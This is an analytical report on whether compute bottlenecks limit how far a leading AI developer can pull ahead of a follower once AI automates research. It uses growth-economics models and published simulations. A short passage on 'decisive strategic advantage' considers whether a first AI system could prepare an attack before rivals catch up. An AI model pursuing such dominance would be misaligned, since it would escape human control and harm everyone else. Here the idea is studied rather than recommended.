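# Research bottlenecks and the capability gap between leading and trailing AI developers

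## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A research bottleneck is an input that limits the pace of research no matter how plentiful the other inputs become. In artificial intelligence, the usual candidates are computing power for experiments, the chips that supply it, training data, human judgement and tests in the physical world. These limits matter for competition between AI developers because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months.

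A developer whose AI systems did all of its research would have a faster research programme as well as a better product. Its rivals would have neither until their own systems did the same. The question is whether the developer's lead would then grow without limit, or whether research bottlenecks would keep it finite.

### Two developers six months apart

The leader is the developer that is ahead, and the follower is the one behind it. Either may be a firm or a national bloc. The leader's head start is the time between when its AI systems become able to do all the research work its staff did before and when the follower reaches the same point. In the case considered here, the two developers have the same number of chips and the head start is six months.

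Many people expect the head start to compound, because the leader's systems would find a better training method, the method would produce better systems, and these would find the next improvement sooner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out this reasoning without endorsing it. On this view, past the threshold any gap "could only grow over time", and at an ever faster rate, so that even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The paper cites, among others, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it plausible that a few months could be decisive if AI progress explodes, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead might become durable.

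Others expect a shortage of computing power to limit the leader's gains. Finding better algorithms often means running large experiments, and automating research doesn't immediately give the leader more chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, or 900 times the thinking work. The interviewers concluded that computing power for experiments would probably still hold progress back. This is thin evidence, since five people were guessing about a situation nobody has seen, though all five do AI research professionally. If computing power is the limit, a follower that automates its research six months later will face the same limit, and both will then advance at about the same pace, with the leader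 ahead by whatever it gained in the meantime.

Cognitive labour (L) is the thinking work in research, whether people or AI systems do it. Research compute (K) is the computing power a developer uses for AI research, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. The compute ratio (k) is the leader's research compute divided by the follower's, and in the example it is 1. Research raises the software level (A), which is how much capability a developer gets from a unit of compute. A doubles when a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute. Growth in A is called algorithmic progress. The capability ratio is the leader's A divided by the follower's. The gap is bounded if this ratio stays below some finite value however long development continues.

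### How the dispute began

The compounding argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such machines to design all later ones and thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

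*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length over whether one small group could use such an explosion to overtake everyone else. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He then pointed to a real team that had come close to trying this. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued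 that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that a competitor pulls away when its output quickly becomes its own input, a property he called recursivity. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson did not see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Engelbart is probably weaker evidence than Hanson wanted, because Engelbart's tools sped up people but left the ideas to them, while the leader in the example has automated the people too. Hanson had a stronger point when he listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts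 protein structures, within seven months of its release.

Both men argued mostly by analogy. Growth economists had meanwhile developed models that express the disagreement in terms of two measurable quantities, the returns to research and the elasticity of substitution.

### Returns to research

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that some people use the term for any such loop and others only for explosive growth. The strength of the loop matters more than which definition is used. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that only part of the possible gain from better systems survives the whole development process, because human review or experimental capacity can become the limit as the volume of work rises.

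Ideas also get harder to find. Pickers in an orchard take the low apples first, and to keep filling baskets at the same rate the owner has to send in more pickers. Charles Jones put this into a growth model in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. New improvements per unit of time are

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers add at a given moment, and β (beta) measures how quickly the work gets harder as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, $L^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. When β is positive, that rate falls as A rises unless L keeps growing, and it holds steady only if A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research (r), which is the percentage growth in software level that follows from 1% growth in research effort, after diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues put r at roughly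 1, on the rough assumption that software level and research effort have each tripled every year.

Now let AI systems do the research, and suppose that a doubling of A lets the same chips do twice as much thinking. L then grows in step with A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A raised to the power λ − β. If r is above 1, every improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though machines do all the work. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress from software improvements alone, with compute fixed, so in this simplest version it requires r above 1. (Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth of this kind, and keep "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.)

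Current systems do only part of the research, so the same authors also make a rough check of whether the present loop could sustain acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude after a gain of about 16 points, which works out to 9% a point. The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising. METR's note, whose writers include two of the paper's authors, says that a substantial acceleration remains possible.

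### Complements, substitutes and the missing oven

The calculation with r left out the queue for chips, which can limit research as a single oven limits a bakery. An elasticity is the percentage change in output from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs unchanged. If a bakery hires 10% more bakers and bakes 6% more bread, the elasticity of bread to bakers is about 0.6. But if it has only one oven, the next 10% will add less bread, and eventually new bakers will add none.

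The elasticity of substitution (σ, sigma) describes how easily one input replaces another. Two brands of flour are close substitutes because a baker who runs short of one can use the other, whereas bakers and ovens are complements. σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm shifts its mix of inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If ovens become 10% more expensive relative to wages and the bakery responds with only 3% more bakers per oven, σ is about 0.3. Inputs count as complements when σ is below 1 and as substitutes when it is above 1. If the number of ovens is fixed, adding bakers raises bread output only towards a ceiling when σ is below 1, but there is no ceiling when σ is 1 or above.

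A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into output and has the same σ at every mix, whether the bakery has two bakers per oven or two hundred. When the output is research effort instead of bread, the ceiling is the speed ceiling, which is the most that unlimited cognitive labour can multiply research effort while compute is fixed. For AI research, a constant σ is assumed partly for convenience, since nobody has data on a laboratory with 900 times today's cognitive labour. Cunningham and colleagues think the form of the true function is unclear, because researchers understand poorly how people and AI systems differ as inputs.

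Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same idea to AI in a 2017 paper on economic growth. They derived conditions under which automation makes growth accelerate or even explode. They also showed that the tasks that resist automation can instead limit the pace of everything else once the automated tasks are cheap. The bottleneck view of AI research applies this to a single laboratory, where experiments are the task that thinking cannot replace.

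Intuitions about σ are easy to get wrong. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares today's laboratories with one that has the same compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects that laboratory to make much less progress should expect a laboratory with a huge and very fast automated staff to make correspondingly more. This does not follow if labour and compute are complements. A bakery that loses nine of its ten bakers loses most of its output, but one that grows from ten bakers to a hundred with the same ovens may gain almost nothing. The comparison is a good test of whether labour matters today but a weaker guide to how much a vast surplus of it would add.

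### Three measures of a lead

People measure the gap between two developers in months, as a capability ratio or in benchmark points, and one measure can grow while another shrinks. The lag in months is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. If the follower repeats the leader's progress t months later, and software improves by a factor g each year, the capability ratio is $g^{t/12}$. The table applies this formula to several growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that include 1.5-fold a year for pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) at small scale, threefold for pretraining in general and tenfold for the whole development process. The 27-fold row is hypothetical and shows threefold annual progress running three times as fast.

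| Yearly growth in software level | Capability ratio for a six-month lag | Same lag in Epoch index points | Lag in months if the ratio stays at 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.2 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| 27-fold | 5.2 | 10.7 | 2 |

The points column is based on the finding that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. It assumes that both developers train on equal compute and that better software raises the index exactly as more compute does. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against that last assumption, so the points are approximate.

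If automation triples the speed of software progress for whichever of the two developers has it, the capability ratio between them triples while the follower stays six months behind. When the leader automates, its six-month lead corresponds to a ratio of 1.7. By the time the follower automates six months later, the leader has made eighteen months of progress at the old rate, and the ratio is 5.2. Both then progress at the same speed, so the ratio stays there. If progress later slows for both, the same six-month lag would correspond to a smaller ratio.

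Benchmark points can also hide the gap between two developers, because both look level once they are near a test's maximum score, however much their capabilities differ. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky makes the related point that progress that looks smooth in hindsight on a well-chosen scale may look sudden on the measures people care about. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows for anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities as effective compute grows exponentially.

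"Months behind" has two meanings. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026) separates the lag from the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need if the leader stopped. In his main scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer ideas are left to borrow as the gap closes. Gan took the six and twelve months from another group's scenario, and his model implies that borrowed ideas make up 81% of the follower's progress at the start. In that group's scenario, the leader covers the first half of a capability scale in about 15 months and the second half in 3. A follower on the same path six months later would therefore not have reached halfway when the leader finished.

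### When a lead is decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder dominate the world. How large these advantages must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 but might not be today. Domination may also take much more than the power to destroy.

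A bounded gap can therefore be decisive if the bound is high, and a gap that grows without limit may not be decisive if the follower can still defend itself. For the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the outcome depends on whether the first AI system can prepare an attack before the next one catches up and prepares a defence.

This report takes these questions in order because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. It starts with how fast one developer can progress on a fixed stock of compute, because that limits how much the leader can gain during a head start, and so how large the gap between two developers can become. Both answers depend on σ, so estimates of it come next. The report then covers data, human judgement and physical testing, which may tighten the limit, and revenue from better systems, which may loosen it by paying for more compute. It compares the resulting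 prediction with the gaps observed between developers. The last sections cover what a given capability ratio lets each side do, whether that amounts to a decisive advantage, and how low σ must be for a lead to fall short of one.

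## Working out how fast one developer can go when compute is scarce

When a leader automates its research, its supply of cognitive labour jumps but its stock of chips stays the same. Forethought's interviewers had in mind a jump to 900 times today's cognitive labour. The CES production function gives the research speed after such a jump for a given value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and compute.

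### The ceiling on research effort

Research effort (R) combines research compute and cognitive labour:

$$R = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The exponent ρ (rho) is calculated from σ. It is negative when the inputs are complements, 0 when σ is 1 and positive when they are substitutes. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters today. If K and L both equal 1 today, R also equals 1, so later values of R measure research effort relative to today's. If a is 0.5, 1% more of either compute or labour would raise research effort by about 0.5%.

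Now hold K at 1 and let L grow. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so $L^{\rho}$ shrinks as L rises. At ρ = −1, a thousandfold increase in labour takes $L^{\rho}$ from 1 to 0.001. With unlimited labour the second term vanishes, which leaves

$$R \to a^{1/\rho}$$

This is the speed ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, $K^{a}L^{1-a}$, and R grows without limit as L grows.

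| σ | ρ | Speed ceiling (a = 0.5) | Research effort with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 30 |

With σ at 0.71, the jump to 900 takes research effort to 85% of its ceiling at once. With σ at 0.91, the same jump takes it to less than 2% of the ceiling, so a developer could keep gaining from extra labour for a long time.

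The ceiling of 5.7 is the most debated. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that scarce compute would probably stop a software intelligence explosion early. Lacking a good estimate of σ from AI research, it used the estimate of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing from Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014). Tom Davidson reconstructed this argument in order to dispute it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He rounded the matching ρ to −0.4 and calculated that, if the CES formula described AI research, software progress could never run more than about six times as fast as today. A σ of exactly 0.7 gives a ceiling of 5.0. Oberfield and Raval lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 0.7 in the version published in *Econometrica* (2021), which gives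 ceilings between 2 and 5. However, factories are a weak guide to AI laboratories, and the direct estimates of σ for AI in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) range from near 0 to well above 1.

The ceiling is also sensitive to a, the weight on compute, which gets much less attention than σ. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 20 if a is 0.3 and 2.4 if a is 0.7. If a developer spends its budget efficiently, a is roughly compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest went to compute, a would be about 0.67 and the ceiling 2.8.

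Two simplifications have opposite effects on the estimated maximum speed-up. Davidson treats R as the speed of software progress itself, whereas in the growth equation from the previous section, speed rises with R to the power λ. If λ is 0.6 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, a ceiling of 5.7 on effort allows only a 2.8-fold speed-up. The formula also treats the chips that run AI researchers as separate from those that run experiments, although a developer can move chips between the two. As its AI researchers need less compute, it can give almost all its chips to experiments. This raises the ceiling once, by a fixed factor, but does not remove it.

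### Why progress slows at the ceiling

A constant research effort does not produce constant progress, because ideas get harder to find. With R in place of L, the growth rate of the software level is

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

in suitable units of time, and r is λ/β as before. Suppose labour is so plentiful that R sits at its ceiling, which we can call M. Set today's software level to 1 and today's growth rate to $g_0$. The growth rate becomes $g_0 M^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. The first two factors are now constants, and the third falls whenever A rises. Growth starts at $M^{\lambda}$ times today's rate and is back at today's rate once $A^{\beta}$ equals $M^{\lambda}$, which means once A has grown by a factor of $M^{r}$.

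Suppose M = 5.7, r, λ and β all equal 1, and software starts at a growth rate that would triple it in a year. With unlimited labour, A rises 5.7-fold in about nine months, a gain that would take nineteen months at a steady tripling per year. By then growth has fallen back to one tripling per year. Progress never stops, but in this case A rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same multiple.

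This may be the source of Epoch AI's claim that, at σ = 0.7, an explosion fizzles out before efficiency improves tenfold. Davidson wrote that he could not tell where the claim came from. If r is about 1, the factor $M^{r}$ is 5.0 at σ = 0.7, which is less than ten.

The result depends heavily on r. In a simulation described below, Davidson and his co-author Thomas Houlden use middle values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which makes r 2.4. The same ceiling then lets A grow 64-fold before its growth rate returns to its starting value, after about two years and four months. With σ at 0.83 and r at 1, A grows 32-fold before that point. This kind of bottleneck sets in gradually, and a developer could gain a great deal before it does.

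### When progress accelerates

Unlimited labour is an extreme case. In a software intelligence explosion, labour is limited at any moment and grows in step with A. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%:

$$s = \frac{(1-a)L^{\rho}}{aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}}$$

A 1% rise in A adds s% to research effort and so λs% to the growth rate, while harder ideas take away β%. Growth speeds up when λs is greater than β, or when

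$$s \times r > 1$$

Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on how s changes as labour grows. If the inputs are substitutes, s rises towards 1, and progress eventually accelerates whenever r is above 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, s stays at 1 − a, so progress accelerates if (1 − a)r is above 1, which requires r to exceed 2 when a is 0.5. If the inputs are complements, s falls towards 0, so s × r eventually drops below 1 and progress begins to slow, however large r is.

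Even if labour and compute are complements, progress can accelerate for a short time. Starting from today's mix of the two, with a = 0.5 and r = 3, it accelerates until labour has grown 5.7-fold if σ is 0.71, and 32-fold if σ is 0.83. But if a developer automates its whole staff at once and its labour jumps 900-fold, r would have to exceed 16 for progress to accelerate after the jump at σ = 0.71, 4.9 at σ = 0.83 and 3.0 at σ = 0.91. The jump itself uses up most of the possible acceleration, so the leader's progress would be fastest on the first day and slow from then on, unless σ were close to 1 or r very high.

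This result depends on the weight a staying fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. With a fixed human staff, adding AI labour on the other tasks again runs into a ceiling, but the ceiling rises each time AI takes over more of the human tasks. At his central σ of 0.61, halving the share of tasks left to people raises it about sixfold. Acceleration can then continue with σ below 1 if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles both the AI labour that a chip supplies and the ceiling. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws from published estimates, but he warns against reading that share as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

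In Tadepalli's model, the scarce input is people. He leaves out compute for experiments, so his result does not show that the compute ceiling would rise. For it to rise, thinking would have to do work that now requires experiments, which would lower a. At ρ = −0.4, cutting a from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to 32, but his calibration contains no evidence on whether a would fall. A developer could also get around the ceiling if better algorithms reduced the compute each experiment needs, so that a fixed stock of chips ran more experiments and K in effect grew with A. That argument depends on what counts as compute, which the estimates of σ have to settle.

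### What Davidson and Houlden simulated

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulated a developer that automates all its research and then gets no more chips. They assumed σ = 1, so the developer has no speed ceiling. The simulation starts with the same 900-fold jump in labour, after which labour grows in step with software.

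They drew four quantities at random from wide ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress just after automation, relative to 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to cognitive labour, or (1 − a)r in the notation used here | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain in speed from more labour in parallel, or λ(1 − a) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

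The median speed-up of 8 is deliberately cautious because weaker systems would probably have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrived. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28, and a simple Cobb-Douglas calculation gave 15. The estimate of the returns started from a computer vision estimate and was adjusted several times, both up and down. Cunningham and colleagues' rough value of 1 for r would put the returns at 0.5 if a is 0.5, and progress would then slow from the start.

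The simulation gave these odds:

| AI progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth at the recent pace | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth at the recent pace | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress here means progress from software and compute together. Since Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, three years' worth requires six years of software progress. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, partly because that version begins further from the limits of software and with higher returns. They ask readers to trust one significant figure at most.

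In the median run, most of the gain comes from the initial eightfold speed-up and little from the acceleration that follows. The model counts a software improvement as a doubling if it is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. On that measure, software had been doubling every three months, and the speed-up shortens this to about eleven days. At returns of 1.2, each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the one before. If nothing else changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into about eleven months, which cannot happen. The model therefore lowers the returns a little with every doubling, until they reach zero at the limits of software. They fall below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress then starts to slow. By that point, the speed has risen by only about a third since the initial speed-up.

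The results therefore depend more on the assumption that σ = 1 than they seem to. With σ at 0.71 and λ at 0.6, a 900-fold jump in labour makes progress only 2.6 times as fast, close to the bottom of the range in the simulation. Davidson and Houlden did cut their estimate of returns by about a quarter to allow for fixed compute, but they made the cut only once. Extra labour does not lose value in any of their runs as compute becomes scarce relative to it. The odds in the table apply if the compute bottleneck is mild, and a reader who thinks σ is well below 1 should lower them substantially.

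### How far software can improve

Even where σ is 1 or higher, software cannot improve forever, because there is a limit to what any algorithm can do with a given amount of compute. Forethought estimates the remaining room for improvement by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24 calculations. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first system able to automate AI research will take about 10^28, which leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or two to six once they allow for uncertainty.

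AI could also learn more efficiently than humans do. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 moments of experience in thirty years, far less than a language model of that size would get. Much of that experience is irrelevant to any particular skill, and brains face physical constraints that chips do not. Davidson and Houlden multiplied their guesses for these and several other factors and got 4 to 14 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. They then cut the top to 10 because they suspected they had counted some gains twice. Adding the two stages gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year.

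Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these are the weakest numbers in the simulation. The largest gain in training efficiency they found was two orders of magnitude in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model). Extrapolating from two orders of magnitude to sixteen is speculative.

Progress may also run out much sooner in particular parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already uses the chip at 50% efficiency, research can at most double its speed. They also consider training that needs two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each takes half the compute and AI cuts one's share to zero, total compute halves and A doubles. A then stops growing until AI starts improving the other process. They call this a growth spurt, in which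 the conditions for acceleration hold only for a while.

The limits of software hardly matter for a developer with low σ, because scarce compute holds it back long before it reaches them. With a ceiling of 5.7 and the simulation's middle values for λ and β, a millionfold improvement in software, the bottom of Forethought's range for the limits, would take about 39 years, even with unlimited labour and annual growth that starts at threefold. The limits determine how far the leader gets only where σ is close to or above 1.

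### Stretching the curve far from today's mix

A CES curve covers every possible mix of compute and labour, including mixes that no laboratory has tried, and some of its implications at the extremes look absurd. If σ is 0.71 and a is 0.5 today, the curve implies that 10% more researchers would have raised research effort by only about a quarter of 1% at an earlier laboratory with a ten-thousandth of today's compute per researcher. A laboratory with ten thousand times today's compute per researcher would gain equally little from 10% more chips. Few people in the field would accept either conclusion, and an objector can fairly say that a curve so wrong at the extremes should not be used to predict the effect of 900 times the labour.

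The value of a depends on how scarce labour and compute are, which weakens a related objection. Suppose two people had the computing cluster of a large laboratory. With a = 0.5, the curve implies that a million colleagues could speed them up only 5.7 times, although real laboratories with large staffs plainly get much more done than two people could. But a = 0.5 suits a laboratory that is short of both inputs, as today's seem to be, since they pay very high salaries and their researchers still ask for more chips. Two people with an enormous cluster would have almost no use for another chip, so their a would be close to 0 and their ceiling very high. If the large laboratory has a thousand times the pair's labour, the curve that gives it a ceiling of 5.7 times its current output gives the pair a ceiling of more than 1,000 times theirs.

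That reply does not fix the curve's implausible implications about the past. One way to fix them is to measure compute by how many experiments it allows near the scale of the largest models, rather than by the number of chips. Training runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments per researcher has changed much less than compute has, and the curve has to cover fewer orders of magnitude. Another way is to stop treating compute and thinking symmetrically. Perhaps extra compute always helps, while extra thinking can multiply the value of a given stock of compute only up to some limit. That would still limit how much AI labour can help the leader, without implying that chips ever become worthless.

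The evidence for the usual values of σ is also limited. Davidson points out that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might do this in weeks. In the extreme, they could do the arithmetic of an experiment themselves, with no separate compute. This would be extremely wasteful, but the possibility means that the ceiling cannot be an exact law.

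These points weaken the case for a ceiling of six, but they don't show that there is no ceiling. Forethought's post puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between about 0.83 and 1. Davidson chose this range largely by judging which ceilings are plausible. After talking to AI researchers about running smaller experiments, stopping failed ones early and improving every layer of the software, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. His argument is reasonable, but because his σ is based largely on a guessed ceiling, it isn't independent evidence about the ceiling.

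He adds that σ makes little difference within this range until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That holds for a tenfold increase in labour, which multiplies research effort by 2.8 at σ = 0.83 and by 3.2 at σ = 1. But a 900-fold increase multiplies it by 10 and 30 respectively, already a threefold difference. He puts the chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five or more orders of magnitude in under a year at 10–40%, a range wide enough to allow for this difference.

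## Working out the gap between two developers

This section applies the equations from the last section to two developers to see how scarce compute affects a lead. Each developer uses only its own chips and software, and neither copies from the other. Copying would narrow the gap, so these results are closer to the widest gap the equations allow than to a forecast.

The calculation first assumes that compute is fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a developer can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. The assumption is reasonable for a head start of some months. Over longer periods, the leader might buy more compute than the follower, which would increase k.

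### The long-run ratio

Suppose that a developer's AI labour is its software level times its compute, so that L grows in step with A × K. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same relation. Doubling a developer's chips then doubles both its experiments and its AI researchers, which doubles its research effort R. Multiplying the growth equation by $A^{\beta}$ and adding up over time gives

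$$A^{\beta} = A_0^{\beta} + \beta\int_0^t R^{\lambda}\,dt$$

where $A_0$ is the software level at the start. The integral is a running total of past research effort. If the leader has k times the follower's compute, and so k times its effort at every date, its total is $k^{\lambda}$ times as large. Once the starting levels no longer matter, its software level is $k^{\lambda/\beta}$ times as high, which is $k^{r}$.

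Better software also supplies more AI labour. If the leader's A is $k^{r}$ times the follower's, its labour is larger by the same factor, and this raises its effort by a further $k^{sr}$, where s is the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1%. That extra effort raises A by another $k^{sr^2}$, which supplies more labour again. The exponents add up to $r + sr^2 + s^2r^3 + \dots$, so the capability ratio tends to

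$$k^{\,r/(1-sr)}$$

This holds only if s × r is below 1. Otherwise each round adds at least as much as the one before it, so the sum and the gap grow without limit. The formula follows from the growth equation, as shown above, and does not come from a published model.

Only the long-run value of s matters. It is 0 when σ is below 1, 1 − a when σ is exactly 1, and 1 when σ is above 1. The table uses a = 0.5 and r = 1.2.

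| σ | Long-run s | s × r | Ratio if the leader has twice the compute | Ratio if it has ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Above 1 | 1 | 1.2 | no bound | no bound |

With σ below 1, the ratio is only a little larger than the compute advantage. In the middle row, the ratio is much more sensitive to r. When r rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the ratio for doubled compute rises from 8 to 64, and at r = 2 it has no upper bound. In the bottom row, the ratio becomes bounded again if r is below 1. At r = 0.8, for instance, doubled compute gives a ratio of 16.

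Only the long-run ratio jumps from 2.3 to 8 as σ reaches 1. With σ at 0.91, s falls towards 0 very slowly. Just after a 900-fold jump in labour it is still about 0.34, and putting that into the formula gives a ratio of about 4 for doubled compute. The ratio would then fall towards 2.3 over a long period. For a σ close to 1, the top row is therefore little use for predicting the ratio in the first few years.

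The condition on s × r also determines whether a single developer's progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues express it as a total elasticity, the percentage rise in new improvements per unit of time when the software level rises by 1%, counting every feedback loop. In the notation used here, it is 1 − β + λs, which exceeds 1 when s × r does. If progress at one laboratory working alone would fizzle out, the gap between two laboratories with a fixed compute ratio should therefore stay bounded.

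### Why a head start fades and a compute advantage lasts

Two people each put £100 a month into a jar, and one starts six months before the other. A year after the second person starts, the jars hold £1,800 and £1,200, a ratio of 1.5. After ten years they hold £12,600 and £12,000, a ratio of 1.05. The early saver is still £600 ahead, but that is a shrinking share of the total. Someone who saves £200 a month always has twice as much as someone who started at the same time and saves £100.

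Software behaves like the jars when s × r is below 1. If s is constant, the growth equation has the solution

$$A^{\theta} = A_0^{\theta} + \theta c K^{\lambda} t, \qquad \theta = \beta(1 - sr)$$

where c is a constant that sets the speed of research. A head start adds a few months to t, which matters less as t grows. Extra compute multiplies t, and this effect never fades. With equal compute (k = 1), the long-run ratio is 1 however long the head start was.

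The gap can also be measured in months. With equal compute, the follower takes the same path exactly six months behind the leader, although the capability ratio shrinks as growth slows. With half the leader's compute and λ = 1, the follower takes twice as long to make the same progress, so it needs four years to do what the leader does in two and ten years to do what the leader does in five. The lag therefore grows without limit, while the capability ratio never exceeds 2.3.

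If savings earn compound interest at a fixed rate, an early saver's balance stays the same multiple of a later saver's, as in the borderline case where s × r is exactly 1. If the interest rate rises with the balance, that multiple keeps growing, as it does when s × r is above 1. In the equations, a head start alone therefore produces the ever-widening gap that Amadori and colleagues describe only if s × r is above 1. When σ is below 1, s × r is never above 1 in the long run, whatever the value of r.

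### A six-month head start, worked through

A gap that fades eventually may still be wide for a while. Take σ = 0.71, a = 0.5, r = 1.2 and λ = 1, and give both developers the same compute. Before automation, each one's software level triples every year, so the leader begins with a ratio of 1.7. When it automates, suppose that its research effort goes straight to the speed ceiling of 5.7. Setting the leader's software level on that day to 1 and measuring t in years gives

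$$A^{0.83} = 1 + 5.2\,t$$

The follower keeps tripling its software yearly, reaches level 1 six months later, automates and follows the same curve.

| Months after the leader automates | Leader's software level | Follower's software level | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.76 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
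| 60 | 52 | 46 | 1.1 |

The ratio peaks at about 4.6 on the day the follower automates. It then falls quickly because the follower makes the rapid early gains that the leader has already made. Two years after the leader automates, the ratio is about 1.4, lower than at the start. These figures come from the equations, with inputs chosen to show the pattern.

The peak ratio of 4.6 is an upper bound for these inputs, because no developer would reach the ceiling immediately. A 900-fold increase in labour raises research effort to 4.8 times its old level, and effort then rises slowly as software improves. The ratio peaks at about 4.2 on that path. Gradual automation would lower the peak further if the follower also speeds up before it has automated everything.

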